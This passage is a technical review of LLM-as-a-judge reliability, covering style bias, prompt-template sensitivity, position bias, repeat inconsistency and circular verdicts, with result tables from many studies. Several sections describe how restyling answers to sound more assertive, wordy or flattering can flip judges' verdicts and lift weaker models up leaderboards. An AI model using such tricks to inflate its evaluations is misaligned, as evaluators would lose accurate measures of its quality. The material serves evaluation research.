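The second experiment used MT-Bench answers. The researchers recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the losing one, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The restyled answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly and 9% when it scored each one separately. The last three columns of the table show these changes in preference, with the scoring result before the comparison result.

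| Judge | Ties, scoring | Ties, comparison | Flips, assertive | Flips, wordy | Flips, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

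Size gave no consistent protection. The larger Llama flipped more often than the smaller one in comparisons, while the larger Qwen flipped less often.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a model could climb a leaderboard this way. They ranked the six models in their MT-Bench data, made the answers of the three lowest more assertive, and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose sharply when Llama-3.3-70B compared answers in pairs. The changes were smaller when the ranking was based on scores given to each answer separately. The risk probably depends on the task, since style seems to barely affect model rankings on questions with known answers. Some leaderboards already adjust their win rates for answer length.

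### Whether stable scores are a sign of robustness

A judge that seldom separates two answers will also seldom change its verdict on them. Suppose restyling makes an answer look 0.3 points better to the judge in both pointwise and pairwise formats. If the judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, the score will rise in only about 30% of cases and the rest will be ties. A pairwise judge could prefer the restyled answer every time. Rounding therefore hides the bias in most cases, and it would hide a real improvement of 0.3 points just as often. A verdict can also stay the same when it should change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge: Concerning Rubric Artifacts* (2026), a judge kept its verdict in 68% to 83% of cases after the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion.

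Tied scores may also have been common because every answer in the matched test followed all the rules. Many of the originals may already have had a 7, the top score, which an assertive tone couldn't raise. It is also unclear how the ties arose, because Tripathi and colleagues define a tie as two identical scores but describe their scores as averages weighted by probability, which are almost never exactly equal. If they rounded the averages or used the most probable score, the unrounded averages might have shown a preference for the restyled answer.

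The leaderboard result gives more reason for suspicion. In the ranking built from scores, the three lowest models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. GPT-4 was far stronger than Alpaca-13B, so a ranking that puts it in the bottom half is stable but inaccurate. GPT-4's low position also means that the researchers restyled different models' answers in the two rankings, and a strong model's answers may gain less from a new tone.

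Similar caution applies to the 9% and 35% figures. On MT-Bench, nobody checked that the restyled answers matched the originals in quality. o3-mini was told not to correct mistakes, but it may still have made a weak model's answer clearer. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how many verdicts flip without any added assertiveness or flattery.

The severity experiment is a better test because it includes real differences in quality. For each IFEval prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. The researchers then made the rule-breaking answers more assertive and measured how often the two larger judges ranked the compliant answer above the assertive one. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed.

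Without the assertive tone, both formats usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, most of all when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but it hardly changed accuracy with scores. For this task, the scores were therefore robust to the tone while still sensitive to broken rules.

That result may not hold for open-ended answers, because a missing step in an explanation is harder to spot without a second answer for comparison than a broken formatting rule is. The experiment also tested only one distractor and two judges from 2024. The judges gave no written reasoning in any of these tests, and Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models partly because they couldn't read those models' token probabilities.

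### Clear mistakes and smaller differences

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that a judge can catch clear mistakes in a test and still miss smaller differences. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash to compare a plain answer with one decorated with source names and citation markers, allowing ties. When the content was the same, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. Extra length alone didn't explain the preference.

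Zhao and colleagues then wrote increasingly strict prompts that told the judge to ignore citations. They tested these prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the decorated one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time with an ordinary prompt, but only 2% of the time with the strictest one, and otherwise declared ties. The strictest prompt was deliberately extreme, but a milder prompt that told judges to put correctness first also lowered Claude's rate to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79.0%.

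All three judges still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the loss of sensitivity. Tripathi and colleagues' severity experiment could have missed a similar weakness in scoring. Zhao and colleagues tested only comparisons, so their results can't show whether scoring has this weakness.

Their results also suggest that style bias does less harm in newer pairwise judges than the 85.8% figure implies. When two answers were otherwise equal, GPT-5.5 usually chose the one with citations, but citations didn't make up for a missing step in the evidence. This kind of bias matters most when the models being compared are closely matched.

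### Why a second answer might draw attention to style

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) compare a pairwise judge to an interviewer choosing between two engineers. The interviewer wants to hire the better engineer but may pick the more fluent speaker, because fluency is the easiest difference to notice. They suggest that a judge that sees two answers together similarly looks at the most visible difference instead of applying its criterion to each answer. They cite psychological studies in which people simplified complex choices by considering only some of the information.

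To see what this explanation requires, suppose the judge chooses according to the sign of:

c × (difference in quality) + s × (difference in style)

Here c and s are the weights the judge gives to quality and style. If two answers are equally good, the first term is zero and even a tiny s decides the verdict. The shortage of ties on matched answers could therefore come from a tendency to avoid declaring ties, so it doesn't show that comparison makes a judge give style more weight. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that pairwise winners were unstable where the two scores were almost equal.

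Jeong and colleagues' explanation holds only if s grows relative to c when the judge sees both answers. The severity experiment supports this explanation, because its answers differed in quality and the assertive tone outweighed that difference in comparisons but not in scores.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described what was wrong with the chosen answer, but the judge didn't give the flaw enough weight. This is only suggestive, since they didn't examine wrong verdicts from pointwise judges in the same way.

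Comparison doesn't always favour the superficial answer. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024), human annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two. Comparison should help when the most visible difference between two answers is that one is wrong.

### Analysing each answer alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues' remedy is PRePair, which they first released in 2024. The judge writes a short analysis of each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other answer. It then receives both answers and both analyses and chooses a winner.

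In one case, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists several, including self-driving cars, voice assistants and medical diagnosis, while the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 was asked to reason and compare in one step, it preferred the list for its breadth. When it analysed the list alone, it pointed out that the user had asked for a single example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

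They tested the method on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. In the table, "separate notes" is a control in which the judge sees both answers but writes about them one at a time. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Scoring | Comparison | Comparison with reasoning | Separate notes | PRePair |
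|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

In the control, judges wrote separate notes with both answers in view, which improved accuracy by less than three points for every judge except Llama. For the weaker judges, most of the improvement came from hiding the other answer during the analysis, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Ordinary written reasoning made four of the six judges less accurate.

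Jeong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.48%. Average accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, from 59.5% to 70.6%. That gain may be too high, because another of their tables gives Llama's plain pairwise accuracy as 61.4%, not 48.6%. If 61.4% is correct, the average gain is about 9 points, and Llama does no better at scoring than at comparing.

The benefit was also smaller for stronger judges. PRePair raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.3 points, or one pair out of 319, and GPT-4o judged only six more pairs correctly when it scored answers separately than when it made plain pairwise comparisons. The dataset's creators designed the bad answers to exploit the weaknesses of LLM judges, so these answers are probably harder to judge than most.

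On ordinary MT-Bench answers, comparison beat scoring by 5.5 to 17.1 points for all four GPT judges. PRePair kept most of that lead, matching plain comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but doing about three points worse for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Some of comparison's lead came from tied scores, since the MT-Bench test used whole numbers. But comparison also won on RewardBench's chat questions, where Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted average scores.

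PRePair adds few calls to pairwise judging because the judge can reuse its analysis of an answer in every comparison involving that answer. For 20 answers, the analyses add 20 calls to the 190 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues tried a related two-step method. The judge first removes the citations from both answers while keeping a record of their evidence and reasoning, then compares the records. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek chose the more complete answer at least 97% of the time. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call. The judge also notes any missing evidence in the first step, so part of the judging happens before the comparison.

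### Newer judges, and style in scores

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating Tripathi and colleagues' format comparison on 2026 judges, but it uses speech instead of text. It tested six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recordings that differed in one controlled way. When one clip was 6 decibels louder, all five judges that could compare clips favoured it, choosing it 58% of the time on average (counting ties as half). Loudness had no consistent effect on the judges' scores. One judge gave both versions identical scores but still preferred the louder one when it compared them.

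Human listeners also favoured the louder clip, with a preference of 61%, so the judges were no more biased than people here. The judges and people differed more when one clip expressed the same meaning in richer language. The pairwise judges' preference for that clip was 71%, while people's was 55%, which couldn't be distinguished from chance. Padding the simpler clip with silence or repeating its words didn't make it win, so the judges weren't just rewarding length. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparison picks up small differences that don't show in scores, and that this sensitivity also gives irrelevant differences more influence.

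Style also affects scores. Four of the five judges in the emotion test changed their scores significantly when a speaker read the same sentence in a different emotional tone.

The effect appears in text too. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers while trying to preserve their scientific content. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored each version separately. Emphasizing the existing results more raised the overall score by up to 0.93 points, and claiming novelty more cautiously lowered it by up to 0.73. Averaged across reviewers and conditions, the rise was 0.29 points and the drop was 0.35, and some reviewers' scores barely changed. The rewriting models could also change tables and captions, so some versions may have been easier to understand.

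Unflattering cues may affect scores more than flattering ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added short labels to answers that seven judges scored from 1 to 10. Negative labels attributed the answer to GPT-2 or claimed that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful, while positive labels attributed it to GPT-4 or claimed wide approval. Across these and other cues, the negative versions lowered scores substantially, and the positive versions had less effect. Tripathi and colleagues tested only features that they expected judges to like, so their 9% figure may understate how easily style can change a score.

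The direction of a bias can also differ between judges. In a 2026 paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, three of five judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter ones. A developer worried about wordiness therefore has to test the particular judge. Testing it in both formats would show whether scoring removes the bias or only hides it.

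## Experiments that change the wording of the instructions

While the restyling experiments changed only the answers, other researchers show a judge the same answers under several templates. A template is the fixed text around the answers in each prompt. Two templates that seem to have the same meaning can still produce different verdicts.

### What differs between templates

| Part of the template | Example of a change | Possible effect |
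|---|---|---|
| Wording of the criterion | "Accurate" instead of "factually correct" | The judge applies a stricter or looser standard |
| Order of the score descriptions | Listing 5 first instead of 1 | The judge favours one end of the list |
| Labels for scores or answers | Letters instead of numbers | The judge favours a particular label |
| Ties | Adding a tie option | Close pairs stop producing a winner |
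| Place of the reasoning | Explanation after the verdict | The explanation comes too late to influence the verdict |
| Output format | Demanding a single letter | Fewer replies are unreadable to the script |

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, included these two templates for checking a statement:

- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

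Answer Y in the leap-year example says that a trip round the Sun takes slightly longer than 365 days. That is factually correct, but a judge could find "slightly longer" too vague to be accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that paired templates allowed the same replies and that neither reversed the question. They didn't have people confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing, so some changed verdicts may be reasonable replies to a slightly different question.

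### Whether rewording affects scores more than comparisons

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 880 items to 25 judges, using two of five templates for each item. They also repeated prompts unchanged to see how often a judge disagreed with itself. The table shows how much less often a judge agreed with itself across two wordings than across two identical prompts. The averages leave out cases where a judge repeated its own verdict less than 90% of the time.

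| Task | Format | Possible replies | Loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | Pointwise | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, merged into high and low | Pointwise | 2 | 7.4 |
| Check whether a statement is true | Pointwise | 2 | 5.7 |
| Choose the better answer | Pairwise | 2 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | Pairwise | 2 | 3.4 |

Rewording changed five-point ratings far more often than it changed choices between two texts. But most of the difference came from the number of possible replies, since merging the ratings into two groups removed about 59% of the loss. The remaining gap between yes-or-no judgments and pairwise choices is about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. The tasks also used different items, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

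A reply with only two options can also hide a change. A judge that goes from being nearly certain of A to barely preferring it still replies "A", while a similar change on a five-point scale may turn a 4 into a 3.

Random variation can hide the effect of wording too. If a judge gives reply k with probability pₖ under one template and qₖ under the other, two replies to different templates match with probability Σpₖqₖ. Two replies to the same template match with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ². The expected loss of agreement is the average of these two minus the first:

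loss = ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

A judge that always gives a 4 under one template and a 5 under the other has a loss of 1. If a judge instead gives a 4 with 60% probability under one template and 40% under the other, and otherwise gives a 5, the loss is 0.04.

This happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79% to 56%, but its agreement on identical prompts fell further, from 99.8% to 68%, so the measured loss shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4.

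In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had 15 researchers, working independently, and 15 language models write prompts for three tasks: judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query, rating its relevance from 0 to 3, and choosing the more relevant of two passages. After removing unusable prompts, they tested the remaining 24 for each task. The table shows the average agreement with human labels for the prompts written by people, with the standard deviation across prompts and two datasets in brackets.

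| Judge | Relevant or not | Rating from 0 to 3 | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.58 (0.37) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.27) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.27) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke describe the ratings as the most sensitive to the prompt, but in their own figures ratings never had the largest spread, for any judge or for either kind of prompt writer.

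These figures don't show that comparisons are more sensitive either. The first two columns give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the last gives the plain share of correct choices. Mistral's ratings barely agreed with people's under any wording, so that agreement had little room to fall. GPT-4o's large pairwise spread may also come from a few prompts that failed. With prompts written by language models, its scores averaged 0.85 and hardly varied. If a third of the human-written prompts had scored zero and the rest 0.85, the average would be 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.40, close to the reported values.

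The output format can cause such failures. On one task in *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies 33% of the time under one set of templates and 12% under the other. Its loss of agreement on that task is therefore weak evidence about its judgment.

### The order and labels of the scores

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report that the scores of unrelated answers shifted when they added an example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt for evaluating a financial assistant. This led them to test five judges on four datasets, changing the order of the score descriptions or replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows results on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores.

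| Template | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters, E to A | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

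Many scores changed, but their correlations with human scores changed little. Li and colleagues didn't run the standard prompt a second time to see how much the scores vary without a new template, and some of these changes would probably have happened anyway.

Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed even more of GPT-4o's scores (45.5%) but generally brought them closer to human scores. A reference answer with a lower score tended to pull several judges' scores towards its own.

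The order of the score descriptions matters partly because choosing a score from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the list so that each score occupied each of the five positions equally often. An unbiased judge would choose each position about 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first (27.8%) and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. Pointwise judges can therefore have a position bias even though they see only one answer. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

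Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to compare it with the normal one. Reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond the noise from repeating the same prompt in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores when the prompt stayed the same but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. Reversal is a harsher test than rewording because it contradicts the convention that higher numbers are better.

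### Constant shifts and changes of order

A new template can make a judge more generous to every answer, or only to some of them. In the notation used earlier for human markers, the score of answer i under template t is:

score = qᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ + error

Here bₜ is the template's effect on all answers and cᵢₜ is its extra effect on answer i. If every answer gets the same template, bₜ cancels out in any ranking, but cᵢₜ doesn't. Suppose two models have average scores of 7.2 and 7.0. A template that lowers both scores by 0.5 keeps the models in order, but one that lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.2 reverses them.

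In Li and colleagues' experiment, reversing the score descriptions changed about a quarter of GPT-4o's scores but barely changed their overall distribution, so the rises and falls must have largely cancelled out. Unlike a constant shift, such changes can alter the ranking of answers to the same question. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, reordering the score descriptions changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

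A model's average score should change less than its individual scores because the increases and decreases partly cancel. The reversed descriptions changed GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average, counting unchanged scores as zero. If the changes were independent, had no overall direction and never exceeded two points, the gap between two models' averages over 80 questions would typically change by about 0.1 points. That could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models, but not of two that are half a point apart. A template that systematically favours one model's style could change the gap more.

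In research-level mathematics, new templates also shifted two judges' scores but left the rankings highly correlated. None of these experiments compares how rewording affects whole-model rankings in both formats. Pairwise verdicts have no scores for rewording to raise or lower, but it can make the judge favour the letter A or B.

### Choosing the instruction with the most balanced verdicts

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, used this imbalance to choose between instructions without human labels. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase a pairwise instruction and measured how often the judge chose A under each version. Agreement with people was highest when the judge chose A about half the time and fell as the split became more uneven.

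Their method, called ZEPO, has GPT-3.5 write new paraphrases, tests them on unlabelled pairs and keeps the one with the smallest value of:

imbalance = |share of A verdicts − 0.5|

It then paraphrases the winner and repeats the process.

This can work because A is the better text in about half of the pairs when their order is random, so a judge that strongly favours one letter must make mistakes. The original instruction for judging coherence had an imbalance of 0.288, which means that the judge gave one letter about 79% of the time. That letter was correct for only about half of the pairs, so at least 29% of all verdicts were wrong. The instruction that ZEPO chose had an imbalance of 0.007.

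Balance alone doesn't make a judge accurate, since random choices would be balanced too. The method works if the paraphrases differ mainly in how strongly they bias the judge towards one letter. It can't detect a paraphrase that changes the criterion. For example, the original instruction for relevance included a penalty for summaries that omitted key facts, but the chosen version replaced this with a requirement to closely match the article's main points.

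Across two datasets of summaries, ZEPO raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. Much of the gain may come from correcting position bias. Judging each pair in both orders also reduces this bias. The table gives average correlations for Llama-3 8B on News Room, one of the two datasets.

| Instruction | One order | Both orders |
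|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Chosen by ZEPO | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Using both orders helped more than changing the instruction, but wording still mattered. Even when Zhou and colleagues averaged both orders, the correlation on SummEval coherence ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across paraphrases. The search only has to be run once, but it takes 60,000 comparisons per criterion on SummEval (five rounds of five candidates, with 2,400 comparisons per candidate). Both judges were small, and a judge that already gives balanced verdicts would have less to gain.

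### Averaging over several templates

Averaging scores across templates reduces the effect of any one template and avoids the need to find the best one. Xu and colleagues compared the average of ten scores given under different orders of the score descriptions with the average of ten given under the standard order. The average over different orders had a clearly higher correlation with human ratings in eight of twelve cases, by up to 0.083, mostly for judges with a strong position bias. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

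Kim and colleagues score each answer in two calls, one with the normal scale and one with the scale reversed, then convert the reversed score and average the two. They report that this makes the result depend less on the scale's direction without reducing agreement with people.

Repeating a single template doesn't have the same effect as changing the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges answered ten questions 20 times with each of two templates, and the majority verdict on several questions changed with the template. One template also included step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than phrasing.

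The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of templates. With 20 answers and three templates, pointwise scoring takes 60 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 1,140. Averaging results across templates also can't remove a bias that all the templates share.

### Newer and larger judges

Some newer judges are much less sensitive to the template. In *JudgeSense*, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29.8 points of agreement on coherence, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. When the scale was reversed on SummEval in Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini lost 24.9 points and GPT-5.4 lost only 4.2. But GPT-5.4 was also less consistent when the prompt stayed the same, changing 13.8% of its scores.

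Other results don't follow this pattern. Llama 4 Scout lost 33.0 points on coherence, more than the older Llama 3.3 70B (22.0), and Gemma-4-31B was the most sensitive open-weight judge in the scale-reversal test.

A judge's size does not reliably predict how steady it is. Li and colleagues found that larger judges were generally steadier, but the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more sensitive to scale reversal than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size among three Qwen3 models. They had dropped three flagship models because of cost, so their results are weaker evidence about the strongest judges.

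## Repeated, reversed and circular verdicts

A judge can give contradictory verdicts even when its instructions stay the same. Researchers test for this by repeating a prompt, swapping the order of two answers, and checking whether verdicts on three or more answers fit a single ranking. These tests are cheap because they don't need human labels. But they measure only consistency, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass all of them.

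### Repeating the same prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports over 10,000 judgments by two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

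The study's flip rate is the share of trials in which the judge's verdict differs from its most common verdict on that question. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%, so most of the flips came from a minority of questions. The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If a judge chooses A in 80% of trials and B in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

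Some of these flips may not be random, because the order of the answers also varied between trials. A judge that always chose the first answer it saw would have a flip rate of about 50%, even with no randomness in its sampling. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell to 2.8%, so most of its flips came from random sampling. GPT-4.1-mini's fell only to 7.9%, and one question still had a flip rate of 50%. The study attributes the remaining flips to small computational differences on the provider's side, but position bias could produce the same pattern.

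The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position, based on answer A winning on 21 of 29 questions. But the study also uses "A" for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have preferred its own answers.

According to the study, 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within a question, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That share looks large partly because nearly all the answers were good, so their true scores varied little. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up only about 8% of the variance. The study's separate reliability figures imply a noise share of about 43% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The combined figure is higher than both, perhaps because it includes differences between the two judges or the two answers.

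The study also claims that judges confidently pick winners when their scores don't distinguish the two answers. The average gap between the answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a significance test showed no overall difference. But that test checked whether one answering model scored higher across all the questions, so differences on individual questions would cancel out if each model gave the better answer to half of them.

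With noise of 0.6 points, the difference between two means of 50 scores each on a single question has a standard error of 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 is unlikely to be chance. The comparisons may therefore reflect small but real preferences, as GPT-5's comparisons did when its scores tied. The study had no human labels for these answers, so it can't show whether the preferences were right.

Taking a majority vote over repeated trials reduces random error. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95%. Voting works best when the judge chooses one option much more often than the other. If it chooses A in 70% of trials, A will win an 11-trial vote 92% of the time, but if it chooses A in only 55%, this falls to 63%.

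### Swapping the two answers

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models judge answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent unless the judge reached the same verdict in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama with one billion parameters. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

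| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

A judge that chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs, so some judges were not much more consistent than random guessing on the hard set. According to the abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases", but the detailed results give 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

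The human figures aren't directly comparable with the models' figures. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human rate includes disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

These rates also combine position bias with random variation, because the models ran at their default temperatures. The direction of the flips helps to separate the two, since random flips should favour both positions equally, while position bias favours one. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the direction of flips for six small judges on two tasks, choosing the easier of two reading passages and the better of two student essays. GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text 97% of the time on the reading passages, but only 3% of the time on the essays. Ministral-3-14B showed a similar reversal, from 89% to 2%. The flips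 were therefore mostly systematic, but a correction based on one task could have made the bias worse on the other.

Feng and colleagues suggest that judges are inconsistent partly because they apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced the inconsistency rate on the hard set by 16.1%, which supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. More reasoning also helped a little. Having several copies of a model debate the verdict usually reduced consistency. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the inconsistency rate on the easy set from 12.9% to 33.4%.

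### Circular verdicts

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a circular pattern that reversing a pair can't reveal. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models in pairs. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders and treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

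Their simpler measure is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts fit no single order. It counts cycles as intransitive, along with cases where A beats B but both tie with C. Three comparisons with three possible results each give 27 combinations, of which 14 are intransitive and only two are complete cycles.

| Judge | Near-even preferences counted as ties | No band for ties |
|---|---|---|
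| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98–8.45% | 0.25–2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87–22.86% | 0.25–1.99% |

The ranges cover four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo had the most violations when all three models were closely matched, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was about the same for every group. Both judges are now old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

Nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed the band for ties. The model often chose an answer by its position, so the average over the two orders was close to 50% and counted as a tie. Its high violation rate therefore came more from ties than from circular preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, may have kept its remaining preferences in a consistent order.

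Position bias also explains much of GPT-4-Turbo's result. In the closely matched group, 67 of its 68 violations involved at least one comparison whose verdict changed with the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, but the only evidence for this in that group is one violation among 217 instructions with stable verdicts.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. One possible reason is that reasoning makes each verdict nearly certain, so when two verdicts conflict, their average is almost exactly 50% and counts as a tie.

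### Violations without a cycle

The simpler measure ignores how strongly a judge prefers each answer, so Xu and colleagues also use a soft measure based on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of beating B, and B a 70% chance of beating C. As in the earlier example, the model then predicts that A will beat C 84.5% of the time. If the judge gives A only a 55% chance of beating C, there is no cycle, because A is still the favourite, but the three preferences are inconsistent under the model. Given 55% for A over C and 70% for B over C, the model predicts that A will beat B only 34% of the time, not 70%.

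Xu and colleagues predict each of the three preferences from the other two in this way. They measure the distance between each prediction and the judge's actual preference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. They then average the three distances. The example scores 0.06 with natural logarithms or 0.09 with base-2 logarithms. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.26 to 0.27.

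A judge can score above zero even if its ranking is consistent. For example, a judge that gives probabilities of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C ranks A above B above C, but it scores above zero because those probabilities don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

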